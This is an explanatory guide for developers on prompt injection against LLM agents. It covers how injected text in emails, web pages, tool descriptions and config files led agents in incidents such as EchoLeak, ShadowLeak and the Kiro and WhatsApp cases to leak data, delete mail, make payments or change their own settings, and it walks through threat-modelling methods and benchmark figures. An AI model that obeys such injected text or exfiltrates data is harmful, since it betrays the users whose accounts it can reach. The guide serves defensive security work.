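# Prompt injection in AI applications: how much protection developers need to add

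## What prompt injection is and who can defend against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which text supplied to the model causes it to follow instructions that its developer or user did not give. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the model's input, and does not need a password or access to the model itself.

A small firm might build an assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies, using a model owned by another company, the provider. The user asks it to summarize the morning's mail and briefly answer anything routine. One message, from a stranger, includes text asking the assistant for the contents of a contract elsewhere in the mailbox. If the model follows that request, the assistant sends the contract to the stranger, while the user gets a summary and may notice nothing.

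OpenAI produced a similar case in its own testing. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser includes an agent, a model that works through a task in steps and acts through tools. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

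According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, before it had a name. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted public examples against the model GPT-3. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which looked at applications that paste a user's text into a ready-made prompt. Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker need not be the user. They planted instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They also listed email assistants as likely targets. One such flaw, known as EchoLeak, was catalogued in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.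 It allowed an attacker to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single crafted email, without the user clicking anything.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application. Someone using the email assistant might try to extract the developer's confidential instructions. Indirect prompt injection works through third-party content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, email, file or tool result, and the victim is the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for the indirect kind, where the attacker is neither the user nor the AI.

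Indirect injection arrives through untrusted content, which is any text or image that someone other than the developer or the user could have written or changed. For the email assistant, that means nearly the whole inbox, including attachments and messages from colleagues that quote a stranger.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, although the user is again the attacker. The jailbreaker wants the model to break safety rules that the provider trained into it, for example by giving dangerous advice. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept confusing the two terms. Under his proposed test, which is quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

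Usage is still inconsistent. The US standards agency NIST put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification in January 2024. A developer who reads a provider's safety claims therefore has to check which attack the provider tested. Good results against jailbreaks are little evidence that the email assistant is safe from prompt injection. A rule against dangerous content wouldn't stop it from sending a contract to a correspondent, because that is an ordinary office task and the only problem is that someone other than the user asked for it.

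### How instructions and emails end up in one sequence

The software around the model is the harness. It feeds the model content, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls, which are requests for an action such as opening a mailbox or sending a message. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the usual loop in six steps, two of them optional. For the email assistant it runs like this:

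1. The harness takes the developer's standing instructions and the user's request and places them one after the other. Descriptions of the available tools go in as well.
2. Some harnesses also fetch background documents from a database and add them.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next.
4. The model writes a tool call, here a request to open the new messages.
5. The harness executes the call.
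6. The harness appends the result, which is the full text of the emails, to everything that came before. It then hands the longer sequence back to the model, and the loop starts again.

The model receives a string of tokens, the word fragments that software splits all text into before a model processes it. Markers between the parts record a role for each message, such as developer, user or tool. The application assigns these roles, according to an early specification from OpenAI (2024), and the model cannot alter them. The same specification let applications use the "user" role as a catch-all for data, so an application could legitimately give a stranger's email the same role as the user's own request.

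| Part of the sequence | Who wrote it | Authority it ought to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The developer | Full, within the provider's rules |
| Request for a summary and replies | The user | Whatever the developer allows |
| Earlier reasoning and tool calls | The model | None beyond the task in hand |
| Text of the emails | Anyone who knows the address | None |

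The last column reflects only what the developer has in mind, and nothing in the sequence enforces it. A role marker is another input to the calculation that produces the next token. Training can teach a model to give the marker weight, but the text of the email enters the same calculation and can influence the result in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this lack of isolation between inputs of different trust levels.

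Experiments suggest that role markers are weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes simple classifiers trained to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training passages differed only in their role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. When a text's style and marker conflicted, the role identified usually matched the style, so text that sounded like a user was classified as user text even inside a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The detailed case study used a fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Newer models may separate roles better, but no provider has shown that the separation is complete.

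### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s on websites that keep their data in a database. SQL is the language programs use to query the database. If a site builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database will run it.

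Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the value, such as a username, separately. The database treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains. In 2022 Willison wished for a language model that worked the same way, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already sold an editing model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that attacks placed in the "input" field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post saying that separating the two looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

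The separate fields failed because they changed how the developer passed text to the model but not how the model processed it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference from SQL to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell commands from values before anything runs, but natural language has no such grammar, so a request in an email has the same structure as one from the user.

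In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. The post recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The email assistant fits this description because it has the right to open the user's mailbox, and the injection lets a stranger without that right use the assistant's access. The post says that marking which text is data can make the trick harder, and that developers should beware of any product whose seller claims to stop it.

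### How to count successful attacks

Researchers and providers measure resistance to prompt injection by the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester invents 20 scenarios for the email assistant, each with its own user request and planted email, and makes 10 attempts in each. If 6 of the 200 attempts succeed, and those 6 fall in 4 of the scenarios, the rate is 3% by the first measure and 20% by the second.

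- Counted by attempt, the attack success rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%.
- Counted by scenario, with one success enough, it is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

Both figures are correct. The second also depends on the tester's patience, since 50 attempts per scenario might well have broken a fifth one.

The tester must also decide what counts as a successful attack. For the email assistant, the sensible choice is private text leaving the mailbox. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, count an attack as successful whenever the model's output reflects the injected instruction. When they assess a separate detector, though, they count every injection it fails to flag, including any that the model would have ignored. Their results therefore compare the two kinds of defence side by side while holding detectors to a stricter standard.

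### Is a general fix impossible, or only missing?

The security writer Bruce Schneier takes the stronger view that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". He wrote this in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), where he also welcomed the model's improved figures. A commenter objected that the paper behind this claim dealt with jailbreaks and did not prove it. The commenter granted that models that read their input as one undifferentiated stream of tokens may always be vulnerable to some confusion about whom to trust, but thought that other architectures seemed possible.

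A proof aimed at injection itself does exist. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that meet three conditions: trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations, no tamper-proof label keeps them apart, and decisions such as whether to call a tool come out of that shared processing. They ask how well even an ideal observer could tell from a representation where a piece of text came from. With both origins equally likely, the smallest achievable error rate is

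½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, the ideal observer would still be wrong 5% of the time. The second half of the argument is about training. The same message can take endlessly many forms through paraphrase, translation or odd formatting, and a provider can train on only finitely many of them, so good behaviour on the training examples guarantees nothing about the rest.

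The argument establishes that training alone cannot certify a model of this kind as safe, which is a weaker claim than "impossible". Pant and colleagues show that no such model can guarantee consistency. Consistency here means that two versions of an email with the same meaning lead to the same decisions about tools, so a model that obeyed the stranger's request in every possible wording would be consistent but unsafe. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a given attack will work. In the paper's small experiment, two open models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. The paper expressly excludes designs that enforce a separation and systems where software outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

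Researchers have begun to build the designs the commenter had in mind. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's first processing step, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the same word has a different embedding depending on whether it arrives as an instruction or as data. Without any training on attacks, this cut the average attack success rate per test case from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection. On a harder benchmark, the rate fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%.

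Zhang and colleagues label every token by origin (developer, model, user or outside source) and add a learned penalty that reduces how much the model's own output can draw on outside text. In tests on four open models of up to 8 billion parameters, three sets of attacks unlike those in training each succeeded in at most 0.05% of test cases. When attackers had full access to the weights of one of these models and adapted their attacks to the defence, they succeeded in about 1.5% of cases, compared with roughly half on the unprotected version.

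Those numbers are striking, but the set-up inflates them. In the attack examples used for training, and in the held-out test from the same collection, only the injected passage carried the "outside source" label, while the document around it counted as user input. An email application could not label a message that way, because it would first have to know which sentences were the attack. It would have to label the whole email as outside text, and a developer would most want to know whether a model trained to disregard such text can still summarise the email.

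Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt a tool call even when the model follows no injected instructions. For example, if an email states a wrong delivery address, the assistant could summarise the email accurately and then include that address in a reply to a supplier.

On this evidence, current designs lack a general fix, but nobody has shown that one is impossible in all designs. That distinction matters more to people who train models than to the firm with the email assistant, which cannot rebuild its provider's model and has to plan for some injections getting through. OpenAI, which can rebuild its own model, wrote in the Atlas post that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

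### The three places where a defence can sit

One place to defend against prompt injection is the model. Its provider can train it to favour the developer's and the user's instructions over anything in a tool result, and can keep training it on newly found attacks, as OpenAI did for Atlas after an automated attacker found a new class of them. The developer of the email assistant doesn't control that training and can change this defence only by choosing a different model or a newer version.

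The provider can also run its own protective software around the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* mentions automated monitoring that scans for injection attempts and blocks them, checks on links, and sandboxing, which confines what a program can reach. Many of these protections belong to the provider's finished products, such as ChatGPT, so a firm that uses the same model through a programming interface may not get them.

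Everything else happens in the application, where the developer decides which tools the harness offers, whose mail the model sees, and which actions need a person's approval. A defence here can work even after the model has followed the stranger's instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's systems cap the refunds. OpenAI advises firms that integrate a model to ask what controls they would place on a human in the same job, and to build those. In the email assistant, for example, the harness could hold every reply to an unknown sender until the user has read it.

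A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is responsible for defending all three places itself. It could retrain the model or even change its architecture, as Zhang and colleagues did, but it has no provider running a monitor in the background.

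## Working out what an injected instruction could do

A developer who expects some injections to get through can still work out beforehand how much harm one could do. The answer depends mostly on what the harness connects to the model, and much less on how the attacker words the message. The firm with the email assistant can do the exercise on paper:

1. List every source of untrusted content. Attachments, calendar invitations, file names and search results all count, and so do the descriptions that come with other companies' tools.
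2. List every kind of private data within reach, whether or not the task needs it. If the assistant's login opens the whole mailbox, the whole mailbox goes on the list.
3. List every tool that changes something. Sending, deleting, paying, editing a settings file and saving a note for later all belong here.
4. List every route by which data can leave. An outgoing email is the obvious one, but any web request also carries information to the server that receives it.
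5. Trace the paths. Take each source of untrusted content, assume that the model obeys whatever it finds there, and write down what it could read, which tools it could call and where the result would end up.

The assumption in the last step is deliberately pessimistic. Models refuse many injections, but a developer who estimates how many while drawing up the inventory will be tempted to leave out paths that only seem unlikely.

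Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) applies a similar method to browsers with a built-in agent. The security firm divides the system into trust zones, one of which is the open internet, and treats each tool as a transfer of data between zones. This helps show when a tool moves data in both directions. For example, a tool that fetches web pages brings in outside content, but it can also send private data out in the address it requests.

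Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has proposed a shorter framework. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) summarises it as untrusted content, actions, blast radius and observability. Blast radius is how far the damage could spread. Observability is whether anyone could see afterwards what the agent did, and is worth recording beside each path.

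### The email assistant, path by path

The assistant described so far reads mail and sends replies. Suppose the firm also lets it delete junk and keep notes between sessions, and shows its summaries in a window that displays images and links. Even in a product this modest, an injected instruction could do harm through at least six paths.

| Where the text enters | What the model could reach | What it would do | Where the harm lands |
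|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email | A contract elsewhere in the mailbox | Send a reply containing the contract | The stranger's inbox |
| A supplier's attachment | Other suppliers' prices | Put the prices into the address of an image or link in the summary | The server at that address |
| A colleague's message that quotes a stranger | Unread mail | Delete it | The user's mailbox |
| A stranger's email | The user's contacts | Send a false payment request in the user's name | A customer |
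| A newsletter | The summary | Report something untrue | The user |
| A meeting invitation | The assistant's notes | Save a false "fact" | A later session |

The path through the supplier's attachment doesn't require a tool that can send anything. The assistant only writes a summary, and the user's own software contacts the attacker's server when it tries to load the picture. A developer who checked the tools one by one would miss this path. The last four paths don't involve data theft, which matters for the two best-known shortcuts.

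### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick check for data theft. An application is vulnerable if it can access private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because an attacker needs data to steal, a way to inject instructions and a way to get the data out.

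A single component can combine untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. Willison's example is GitHub's official tool server, built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools from different makers to a model. The server could read private code and public bug reports, which an attacker could file, and it could propose code changes in a way that exposed the private code. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from ChatGPT to Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Someone who combines tools from several vendors can't count on any of those vendors to do this.

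The trifecta tests only whether an attacker could steal data, so an application can pass it and still be able to destroy things. If the firm stopped the assistant from sending mail and no longer displayed images or links, no private data could leave by those routes, but a stranger's email could still lead the assistant to delete the user's unread messages.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list and widens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

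- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, so deleting mail and making payments now count. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an "Email-Bot" much like the firm's assistant. The developer can remove A by letting the bot read only mail from trustworthy senders, remove B by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

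Filtering by sender is difficult because a trusted colleague can forward or quote a stranger's text. The filter has to check who wrote each passage as well as who sent the message.

An agent without B, access to sensitive systems or private data, can still do harm either way. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". But an agent that reads web pages (A) and can spend money (C) counts as having B only if the developer regards a payment account as a sensitive system. A developer who thinks only of private data would conclude that the agent lacks B and let it shop unsupervised.

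The rule counts properties within a session, so it can miss attacks that use an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. The email assistant could save a note from a stranger's message during a session without access to private data, then act on it days later with access to the whole mailbox. Neither session breaks the rule unless the developer treats saved notes as untrusted content.

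Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover less serious results, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. If an agent has all three properties and runs unsupervised, the developer has good reason to hold back the launch. Even if it has only two, the developer still has to trace how an injected instruction could cause harm.

### Exits that developers overlooked

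Public incidents are useful for checking an inventory because they show paths that competent teams missed. The standard example is EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that needed only a crafted email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the flaw was serious because Copilot had access to the rest of the organisation's content. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in an outbound request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

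Copilot had a similar problem before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email led the assistant to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon responded to a comparable weakness in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying any links. EchoLeak later leaked data from Copilot without a click, so Microsoft's earlier fix had not blocked every way for data to get out.

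ShadowLeak was a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail account and the web. A crafted email led the agent to collect sensitive mail and request a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims. A related set of flaws, which the security firm Radware named ZombieAgent, affected ChatGPT's connections to other apps and included ways for an attack to persist and spread. OpenAI patched them on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

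### Entry points beyond emails and web pages

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to WhatsApp. The user had installed a legitimate tool server for WhatsApp and a second server that belonged to the attacker. The attacker's server had no access to WhatsApp, but it supplied a tool description containing injected instructions, which the model read along with the other tool descriptions. The agent then used the legitimate server to send the user's message history to the attacker in an ordinary WhatsApp message.

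Neither server would have looked dangerous in an inventory that examined each separately. The attacker could also change the description after the user had approved the server. The remedy is to record the approved description, reject changes until someone has reviewed them, and limit what one server's text can make another server do.

Coding agents have an equivalent in the project files they load automatically. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor treat certain files as authoritative instructions at the start of every session. The report discusses attackers who use such files to jailbreak their own agents. For a developer, the concern is that an outsider could change one of these files in a shared project.

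Several more cases became public in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days. One of them attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Adversa AI's digest for the month also includes that flaw, along with flaws in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, Amazon's coding tool Kiro and Claude's memory. The Hacker News (2026) describes the Chrome case in more detail, and The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* covers the ChatGPT flaw.

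| Product | Entry point | Data or action reached | Exit or effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension, which forges the user's click | Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | Claude reads private data without a request from the user | Needed: verify that a person clicked. In the default mode, Claude still asks for approval |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents | A tampered link | The employee's connected apps, without the usual approvals | A new agent takes orders from the attacker every five minutes | Needed: confirm with the user before a link creates an agent |
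| Kiro | Hidden text on a web page | Kiro's own settings file | Kiro starts the attacker's tool server with the developer's privileges | Amazon's fix in version 0.11.130 |
| Claude's memory | A web page with links to follow | Stored facts about the user | The pattern of addresses that Claude requests reveals the facts | Needed: restrict link-following while private memory is loaded |

The first two rows are exceptions to Adversa AI's conclusion that every exploit that month entered through content the agent read. In both, the attacker forged a request from the user, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have carried it out. Anthropic restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks in May, but the forged click still worked in the version current on 7 July. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported that researchers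 had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five browser products. A developer should therefore add any software that can submit a request in the user's name to the list of sources.

The Kiro case also shows that an agent able to edit its own settings can add tools after the developer has drawn up the inventory. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* described the same weakness a year earlier in another coding agent, Amp. For any tool that writes files, developers therefore need to check whether the harness or another trusted program later reads those files as configuration. Amazon's fix did not close every path to attack. In August, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reported that crafted content in a project could lead Kiro to send out sensitive data once a user opened the project and messaged the agent.

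Agents that work inside a browser are the hardest to inventory, because they can use every account the user is logged in to. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm Zenity Labs presented a class of attacks called PleaseFix. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge among the targets. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that, after a single request to Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox, the attack extracted the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The task required access only to the inbox. A separate browser profile, logged in only to the accounts the task needs, would have kept most of the rest out of reach.

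### How often attackers try it

All the cases above were demonstrations by researchers. Criminal use of prompt injection is harder to measure, and the available figures count different things. Text planted on a website is an attempt. If an agent obeys that text in a laboratory, the test shows that the attempt could work. A victim is someone whose own agent obeyed the text and who lost something as a result.

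In April 2026 Google published the largest public scan for attempted prompt injections. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an agent delete the user's files.

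Google judged the malicious attempts unsophisticated, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the underlying count was not published, so developers can't use this figure to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter such a page. The archive also excludes most social media, and the search could have missed unusual wording.

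*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security firm Zscaler, reports tests of agents against two live scams. One was a fake documentation site whose hidden text told coding agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler gave a test agent web browsing and payment tools, set no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

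The other scam was a site that impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and contained hidden text telling models to treat it as the authoritative address. Two of the 26 models rated it legitimate. GPT-5.4 did so when it was shown the fake alongside other websites but not the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it was shown only the fake. No model made the mistake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

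Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test. The scams were real, but there is little evidence of victims. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, though none matched the small amount the site requested. Zscaler suspects that those payments may have come from earlier scams. Its research director, Amit Banker, also suggested that the attacker chose a low price to stay within agents' usual spending limits. The payment scam needs no private data, so it falls outside the lethal trifecta, and a cap on each purchase would not stop repeated small payments.

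Other reports describe more motives but no additional victims. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 documented 22 techniques on live websites, including what it called the first observed use of injection to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (September 2026) reported that a hacking group had put injected text into its malware to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. That group wanted the tools to fail at their job, an effect that developers of any automated reviewer should add to the inventory.

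Some figures that appear in discussions of AI security don't measure prompt injection. Check Point Research found that high-risk prompts to AI tools doubled from 2% to 4% in a year, but this refers to the risk of organisations exposing sensitive data through their own use of AI. On present evidence, the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 doesn't count as a case of prompt injection either. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised internal AI tooling, but it traces the breach to malicious software that an engineer downloaded and doesn't mention prompt injection.

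Google, Zscaler and Unit 42 examined websites but not mailboxes, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the email assistant. An attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, but can send an email directly to a chosen person. The low quality of attacks on the web is therefore a poor guide to what a targeted firm might receive by email.

### What 6,000 failed attempts can show

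In one public experiment, Fernando Irarrázaval set up a test copy of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, gave it secrets to keep and invited people to extract them by email. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data out because an email asked it to. The challenge cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it was receiving so much mail.

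This is real evidence that casual attacks on a recent model often fail. Willison took it as consistent with other signs that providers' training has made injection much harder. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the number can support. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the probability of 6,000 failures in a row would be

(1 − *p*)^6000

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0005. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate per attempt of up to 1 in 2,000. An application that reads mail for thousands of users could receive that many attempts in total without any one user noticing a flood.

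Even that limit holds only for attempts like the ones in the challenge. Those attempts were not independent samples of everything an attacker might do, and many may have repeated the same ideas. A skilled attacker with a new method could succeed on the first try and then repeat the attack on other users. The challenge also measured only whether the assistant leaked a secret that its instructions told it to protect. A working email assistant has a harder task, because it must send some private information to some correspondents and can't simply refuse. The challenge also did not measure whether an email could make the assistant produce a misleading summary.

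Results from other applications that summer were less reassuring. Two days before Willison's post, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. The PleaseFix demonstration followed in August. These attacks were on different products, possibly running different models, so they don't contradict the challenge's result, but they show specialists succeeding where a crowd of volunteers had failed. Willison still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

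## Reading the susceptibility figures that providers publish

The firm with the email assistant has now listed the paths along which an injected instruction could do harm. It assumed that the model always obeys such instructions, but real models usually don't. Providers measure how often a model obeys them and publish the results in a system card, which reports the tests they ran on the model at release.

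Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has more than 200 pages, nine of them on prompt injection. Those nine pages are in a chapter on "agentic safety", right after tests of whether the model will help a user who asks for malware or covert surveillance. Those tests concern misuse by the user, so their refusal rates don't measure resistance to injection.

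The two kinds of result can also differ for the same model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, but it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions, and developers should read that warning in full before choosing the model.

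Press coverage also confuses prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a spring 2026 comparison of what providers disclose about prompt injection, VentureBeat cited a success rate against GPT-5.2 that rose from 4.3% to 78.5%. Those figures came from jailbreak tests by the firm Promptfoo.

Once a developer has found a figure that really concerns prompt injection, these are the facts to write down next to it:

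- who wrote the attacks, and whether the attacker could change them in response to the model under test
- how many scenarios there were, and how many attempts the attacker had in each
- what the testers counted as a success
- which protections were on, and whether the named model gave all the answers

The last item may look odd, but for some current models it changes the meaning of the number completely.

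### Replayed attacks from a public competition

The best figure for comparing providers comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, created it with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions in which participants write injections against leading models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes this work. Gray Swan removes duplicate attacks, keeps those that worked across many of the target models, and replays them against newer models.

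The version covering the first two quarters of 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, or about 49 per scenario. The scenarios involve coding, tool use (as with the email assistant), or computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface as a person would. The attacks are meant to trigger harmful, irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making a payment.

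Gray Swan's headline measure is success within *k* attempts, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Anthropic gives it for three of its own models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The least susceptible model from another provider in that comparison was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI documented two days after Anthropic's card came out, scored 8.5% on the same benchmark.

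Anthropic published this comparison, in which it came out ahead, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the main known difference in set-up works against Anthropic. The Claude models ran without any protection aimed specifically at prompt injection, while Gray Swan tested the other models through their public endpoints, which may include such protections. The gap between the models without protections could therefore be wider than the published one. The comparison with Qwen 3.8 is less direct, because Gray Swan didn't test it on computer use, where Fable 5.1 did worst, so its overall figure covers a different set of tasks.

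Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions. Participants tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models nobody attacked. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but a firm that still uses an older model may no longer find it in the results.

The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so nobody rewrites one after Fable 5.1 resists it. The benchmark includes only attacks that worked on several models, which makes it harder than a random sample of the competition's attacks, but the score still measures resistance to known attacks. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on how the target responds, is a harder test.

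### Attackers trained on the test scenarios

Gray Swan's other tool, Shade, is an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, then runs it unchanged against the latest models in the same scenarios. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

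Shade therefore adapts during training, but not to the model whose score appears in the card. In other ways, the test gives the attacker advantages. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target deployment and risks detection with every repeated attempt. That is true of a firm's private email assistant, but if the firm sells the assistant to the public, an attacker can subscribe, send injections to their own mailbox and practise for as long as they like.

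In coding, 9.26% of Shade's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. On the other benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts only 1.0% of the time. The coding figure mostly reflects an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs safety classifiers that look for cybersecurity and biology content, and when one is triggered, a fallback model answers instead of the requested one. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 itself, and no attack succeeded in any of those.

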